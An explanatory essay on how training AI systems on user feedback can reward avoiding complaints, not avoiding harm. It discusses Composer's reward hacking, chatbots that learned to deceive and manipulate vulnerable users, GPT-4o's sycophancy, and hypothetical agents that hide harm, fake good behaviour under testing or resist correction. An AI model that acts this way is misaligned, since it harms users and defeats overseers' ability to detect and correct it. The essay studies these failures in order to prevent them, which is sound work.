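If the tidying robot's owner hasn't complained for a month, the robot may have stopped throwing away things the family wants. Or it may be burying drawings at the bottom of the bin, leaving every sheet of paper on the floor, or falsely telling the owner that the tax office no longer accepts paper forms. All four behaviours prevent complaints, so training on complaints rewards all four, which is the central objection to teaching common sense through negative feedback.

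In the earlier example, the robot earned 1 point for binning a sheet and 0.8 for putting it on the table, and lost 10 for each objection, so training favoured the table. Now suppose the robot can also bury a sheet at the bottom of the bin. This earns 0.95 because it takes slightly longer than dropping the sheet in, and owners find and object to only one buried sheet in a hundred. Burying averages 0.95 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.85 points, more than the 0.8 for the table, so training now favours burying, and the family loses as many tax forms as if nobody had ever objected.

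Doubling the penalty lowers the average for burying to 0.75, so the table is again the better choice. But if owners never find the buried sheets, no penalty is large enough to discourage burying. The robot can learn to bury sheets without any intention to deceive if it buries one by chance while exploring and earns more than usual, much as the Road Runner program found its corner of the screen.

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on happy faces

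People argued about this problem long before anyone trained a chatbot on users' reactions. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into much more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that people's happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it.

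*Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* explains why Hibbard preferred this to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that every set of laws has ambiguities and conflicts that only an intelligent judge can settle, and that human judges could not keep up with machines far more intelligent than themselves. He also foresaw that a machine maximising average happiness could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He expected the machine to predict people's future happiness, so that it would weigh their long-term good against immediate pleasure.

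Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked in a draft chapter whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) made three complaints. First, Yudkowsky had followed the quotation with a story about a failed army experiment with neural networks, which Hibbard had never proposed to copy. Second, anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human, and tiny pictures would not fool it. Third, Yudkowsky had ignored a newer design from 2004, in which one learning process keeps updating its definition of human happiness, guided by whether people agree with it, while a second learns behaviour that produces happiness in that sense.

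In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that labelled examples never fully determine a concept. A black-and-white image of two pixels by two can take 16 forms, and there are 65,536 ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles. After a teacher has labelled ten of the images, 64 of these ways still fit every label. An image of 256 pixels by 256 can take 2 to the power 65,536 forms, so any realistic set of labels leaves a vast number of possible concepts. The learner's built-in tendencies determine which one it adopts. People reject a microscopic sculpture of a smile because they know what they want from the machine, and the training photographs don't contain that information.

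His other argument applies even if the machine recognises smiles perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it could fix their faces into permanent smiles. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 design would fail in the same way, with the machine mass-producing things that resembled people agreeing with it.

Hibbard was right that recognition would improve, and models trained on human text now share many human categories. This weakens the argument about labels, but the argument about power doesn't depend on recognition errors. A tidying robot that reads its owner's face perfectly still gets as much reward for hiding a loss as for preventing it. Hibbard's emphasis on long-term happiness would help only if the robot, in its predictions, counted an owner who never learns of the loss as worse off.

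### Byrnes's critique of Silver and Sutton

Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, in which users' satisfaction adjusts a reward built from measurements, drew a similar objection within weeks. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems built around reinforcement learning, agrees with them that powerful future systems will probably learn mainly from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that their plan for controlling such systems would fail.

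Byrnes starts with the paper's example of an agent that improves a user's fitness. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force people to provide good feedback. Silver had also used the example of a system that makes paperclips in a podcast, though he said he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replied that the system could reduce people's signs of distress by threatening or altering the people instead of making fewer paperclips.

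Byrnes thinks the upper level of the scheme doesn't solve this. He imagines a reward made from 100 measurements, with user feedback setting the weight of each. If every combination of weights would lead a very capable agent to do something dangerous, even a clever way of choosing among them won't help. He acknowledges that Silver and Sutton described the scheme only vaguely and that he may have misread it.

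His claim about timing matters most for trial and error. An agent that plans ahead compares its plans using a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward each one will bring. It receives the actual reward only after it acts. If the tidying robot overestimates the value of recycling a tax form, the owner's objection corrects the estimate for next time. But if the robot's plan is to copy itself onto a computer that nobody supervises, or to rewrite its own reward function, people may no longer be able to correct it after it acts.

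Developers currently deal with bad behaviour by switching the system off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while and to yield impressive products. He thinks it will stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent would behave well while anyone could correct it. Before agents reach that level, developers might see a few clumsy attempts at concealment, but he expects them to train those away and conclude that they have solved the problem.

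Byrnes accepts the apparent kindness of today's chatbots as some evidence of what they will do, because language models pick up much of their conduct by imitating human text, and most people have inborn drives that make them care about others. An agent whose behaviour came almost entirely from reinforcement learning would have neither those drives nor that imitation as a source of kindness. Byrnes thinks a reward function that produces real compassion probably exists, but says nobody knows how to write it.

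In February 2026, Byrnes returned to the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. The optimist complains that Byrnes can't just declare ruthlessness the default and leave everyone else to disprove it. The complaint is reasonable, because no one can test agents that don't exist. The point about timing is more secure, since feedback can't undo an irreversible act whatever the agent's motives were. But any claim about how often a capable agent would choose such an act is a prediction.

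Sutton replied on the social network X within a day of the 2025 critique, and Byrnes answered him there. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether AI systems are themselves threatening or whether people project the threat onto an unfamiliar "other", given that the systems don't exist yet. Byrnes responds that Silver and Sutton readily use their reasoning about future agents' algorithms to predict what the agents will be able to do, and that the same kind of reasoning applies to what the agents will pursue.

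### What a punished child learns

The comparison with a child seems somewhat reassuring. In an online conversation with Yudkowsky, the writer Scott Alexander said that a child who is punished for stealing learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing" (Alexander and Yudkowsky, 2023). A few people learn only the second rule, but most develop a real aversion to theft. Alexander asked why an AI system shouldn't do the same.

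Yudkowsky answered that punishment and example trigger moral development that evolution has already prepared in children. Cold weather similarly triggers thicker fur in some animals, but the cold doesn't contain instructions for making fur, and a species without the inherited machinery won't grow any. He added that the Soviet Union tried to raise a new kind of person through training but produced ordinary people.

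Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. A clumsy five-year-old tries both rules, but gets caught even when the theft seems safe. The child settles on "never steal" and doesn't test it again after becoming clever enough to get away with it. Yudkowsky agreed that a child could learn never to press a red button this way, even if pressing it were harmless whenever a blue button was also down, but he did not think this explained stealing. People do better at a certain logic puzzle when it involves catching cheats than when it involves letters and numbers, and he took this as a sign of an inborn ability to catch cheats.

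Alexander then asked whether engineers could copy the brain's structure and give the copy a child's experiences. Yudkowsky said that current training could not use those experiences the way a brain does. He estimated that human genes hold about 7.5 megabytes of wiring instructions. Evolution refined those instructions, while AI developers adjust enormous networks directly. Alexander concluded that he had confused what evolution learns with what a child learns, and they left the topic unresolved.

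His clumsy child still points to something a developer can control, which is how often people notice the robot's mistakes. If the robot gets caught every time it bins a drawing, then "never bin drawings" and "never bin drawings that somebody will miss" earn the same reward, so training can't separate them and the robot may adopt either. If the robot sometimes isn't caught, the second rule earns more. With the points used above, binning a sheet that nobody will miss earns 1, compared with 0.8 for the table. A developer should therefore begin training where people will notice almost every mistake. This wouldn't be a permanent fix, since a robot that keeps exploring may later discover that nobody is checking any more.

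### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trained its agent Composer on the reactions of live users. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) explains that Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer. The company therefore gets the training signal from real users, in a cycle that takes about five hours.

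1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. The company converts these responses, drawn from billions of tokens (words and pieces of words), into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing important has become worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

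The speed matters because it lets the model learn almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. Training on an older version's behaviour would make it easier to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. Even so, the signal is noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions.

Cursor compared versions of its agent by giving them to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. An agent could draw fewer complaints without doing better work, so the lasting edits are better evidence that it improved.

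Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples brought no negative reward. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second case was harder to spot because asking the user questions looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

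Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and interprets reactions. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack in live training becomes a kind of bug report, because real users trying to get work done are less forgiving.

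This argument depends on a condition they state themselves, that the reward captures what users want. In both examples it didn't. Training rewarded needless questions even though users may well have found them annoying. Cursor's staff stopped this after looking at a figure that wasn't part of the reward. Code also suits this kind of checking better than housework does, because a programmer often finds out within the hour that an edit doesn't work.

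### When asking a question pays

Cursor hasn't published its reward formula, but a simple example can reproduce the problem. Suppose a successful edit scores +1, a failed edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. If p is the chance of success, an edit scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is below zero whenever p is under 50%, so the agent scores higher by asking a question, even if the answer won't help.

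With a 0.2-point penalty for asking a question, the agent now does better to edit whenever 2p − 1 is greater than −0.2, which means whenever p is above 40%. Below 40%, it still asks, even if the answer won't be useful.

A better scheme would also count the edit that follows the answer. If the answer raises the chance of success from p to q, asking has an expected value of 2q − 1 − 0.2, compared with 2p − 1 for editing straight away. Asking is then better only if the answer raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

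The right line also depends on how serious the harm is. If the tidying robot gains 1 point for binning a worthless sheet, loses 10 for binning a wanted one, and loses 0.2 for asking, it should bin without asking only when it is more than 89% sure that nobody wants the sheet. A small penalty for asking can discourage pointless questions about flyers and still leave the robot asking about tax forms, but only if the penalty for binning a wanted sheet reflects the damage. Meta's chatbots, trained to win hearts, moved in the other direction and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Neither company had set out to change how often its system asked.

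### Models that learn to manage their users

Asking too many questions is a mild way to avoid blame. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for worse ones. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot toward the best-rated answers and away from the worst-rated ones.

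| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user feels tempted by drugs, violence or theft | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A booking fails where the user can't see it | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Advice that led to an experience they enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
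| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Real users would not all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues reran the first situation with a mixed population. In one version, only 2% of users were gullible or dependent enough to approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the background information it was given and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when that information didn't describe the user as gullible.

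An average approval rating would barely reveal that a system gives vulnerable users harmful encouragement. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of sensible advice but only 30% of vulnerable users do, while 90% of vulnerable users approve of harmful encouragement. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone sensible advice gets 79% approval. Giving only the vulnerable users harmful encouragement instead raises approval to 80.2%, which looks to the developer like a modest improvement.

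Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at detecting this behaviour.

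Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. When the chatbot targeted only 2% of users, its scores matched those from before training. Adding safety examples improved some scores without making the chatbot less harmful. Williams and colleagues also let the chatbot write private reasoning before it answered. It usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

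The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it would do so with real people. Williams and colleagues picked situations where they expected trouble and call their setup for harmful advice unrealistic. They did not test on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. As partial support, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which used real people and found that training a model on annotators' ratings can teach it to mislead them about facts and code.

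### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, a similar problem appeared in a real product. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. This was an early assessment, and the company did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

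Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and no test measured it. OpenAI released the version based on the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI realised by Sunday, April 27 that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to test for flattery before each release and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. In a separate post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

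The quick reversal partly supports Cursor's claim that real users are hard to fool, since a public backlash exposed what the tests had missed. But the same population had supplied the ratings and the favourable trial results. Later complaints also pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that it lacked the older model's personality and had forgotten their rapport. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users and in October announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like it. The complaints showed what those users missed, but could not show whether attachment to a chatbot was good for them.

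### Tests of what the system learned

A developer can test directly whether a system avoids harm or only avoids complaints. The simplest way is to remove the chance of a reaction and see whether the system's behaviour changes. The developer could plant worthless copies of tax forms among the flyers, on some days while the owner is in the room and on others while the owner is away. For a chatbot that books tickets, the developer could make the booking fail and let only half of the users see the error. Developers can also present the same request from two users who differ only in how easily led they seem, as Williams and colleagues did when they compared the chatbot's reasoning.

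These comparisons need many cases, so planting forms works better than waiting for real ones to turn up. If the robot throws away 1% of the planted forms while somebody watches and 3% when alone, the developer needs about 760 forms in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 1 and 3 in 10,000, the number rises to about 78,000.

The developer should also measure outcomes without relying on complaints. Staff could photograph a sample of the paper before the robot starts and look for it afterwards. Comparing losses, complaints and the amount of work done helps distinguish between the four explanations for a month with few or no complaints.

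| What the robot learned | Losses found by checking | Complaints | Paper sorted | Owners' knowledge of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To do no harm | Fall | Fall | About the same | Few losses to know about |
| To hide the harm | Stay high | Fall | About the same | Owners don't know |
| To do nothing | Fall | Fall | Falls | Few losses to know about |
| To influence the owner | Stay high | Fall | About the same | Owners know, but accept them or blame somebody else |

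Suppose complaints fall from 50 to 10 a month while the losses that staff find fall only from 100 to 90. The robot has mostly become better at avoiding complaints, since owners used to complain about half of the losses and now complain about one in nine.

Unfamiliar cases show how far a lesson extends. If a robot has learned to keep children's drawings, testers might show it a pressed flower, a concert ticket or a note on the back of an envelope. Near-misses, such as a printed colouring page, show whether it now keeps everything. Testers also need cases that resemble the training. The harmful habits in Williams and colleagues' experiment often carried over to related conversations, but general tests missed them, probably because those tests lacked the cues that triggered the habits.

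### Asking again once the consequences are known

Another option is to collect ratings after people find out what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach both to train chatbots and to check them. The chatbot advised shoppers on three products and could see each product's features and price, which the shoppers had to ask about. During training, a language model played the shoppers and supplied about 10,000 comparisons between conversations.

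The researchers scored the shopper's actual benefit separately from their satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who paid $1,250 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $1,000 would score 0.8.

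When the simulated shoppers rated the conversation right after it ended, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one case the chatbot claimed two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed, although neither did. Liang and colleagues then trained a second version with hindsight. A language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the shopper rated the conversation only after learning whether the product was suitable. The simulation doesn't need the chatbot's statements as input, so a false promise can't improve the simulated result.

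The researchers tested both versions on 200 people. Each person received a requirement that a product had to meet, questioned one chatbot and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the conversation immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
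| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots equally good. The misleading one could be identified only because its second rating was more than a full point lower. The same test for the tidying robot would be to ask the owner about the clear floor that evening and again after the tax deadline.

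The shopping task was unusually easy to judge because the researchers supplied the requirement and one fact showed whether a product met it. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so that rating can't reveal whether the chatbot talked them out of a good purchase. The booking chatbot learned to do something similar once lying was no longer rewarded. Hindsight ratings can also come too early, as in Williams and colleagues' third situation, where users rated the chatbot after following its harmful advice but before experiencing the harm. Liang and colleagues note that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

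### What a pass leaves open

A robot that passes all these tests could still have a rare fault. If it handles 1,000 planted forms correctly, its true error rate on such forms could be as high as 0.3%. The developer also chooses the planted forms based on their own idea of what a family values, so the forms may not include the papers that this family would miss most.

The robot may also have learned to recognise tests. Photocopied forms and an owner who keeps leaving the room could become cues for careful behaviour, just as signs of gullibility became cues for harmful advice. Byrnes's hypothetical agent would deliberately pass the tests to avoid being corrected. If an agent can tell when somebody is checking, no test of its behaviour can rule out that it behaves well only during tests.

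Using the tests for training weakens them further. If failing a test lowers the reward, the system learns to avoid failing it as it would any other negative reaction, and the booking chatbot shows how a system can get past a filter without becoming honest. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of training. Even then, a pass applies only to the version tested. At Cursor's pace, the company could release four newer versions before a day-long test finishes.
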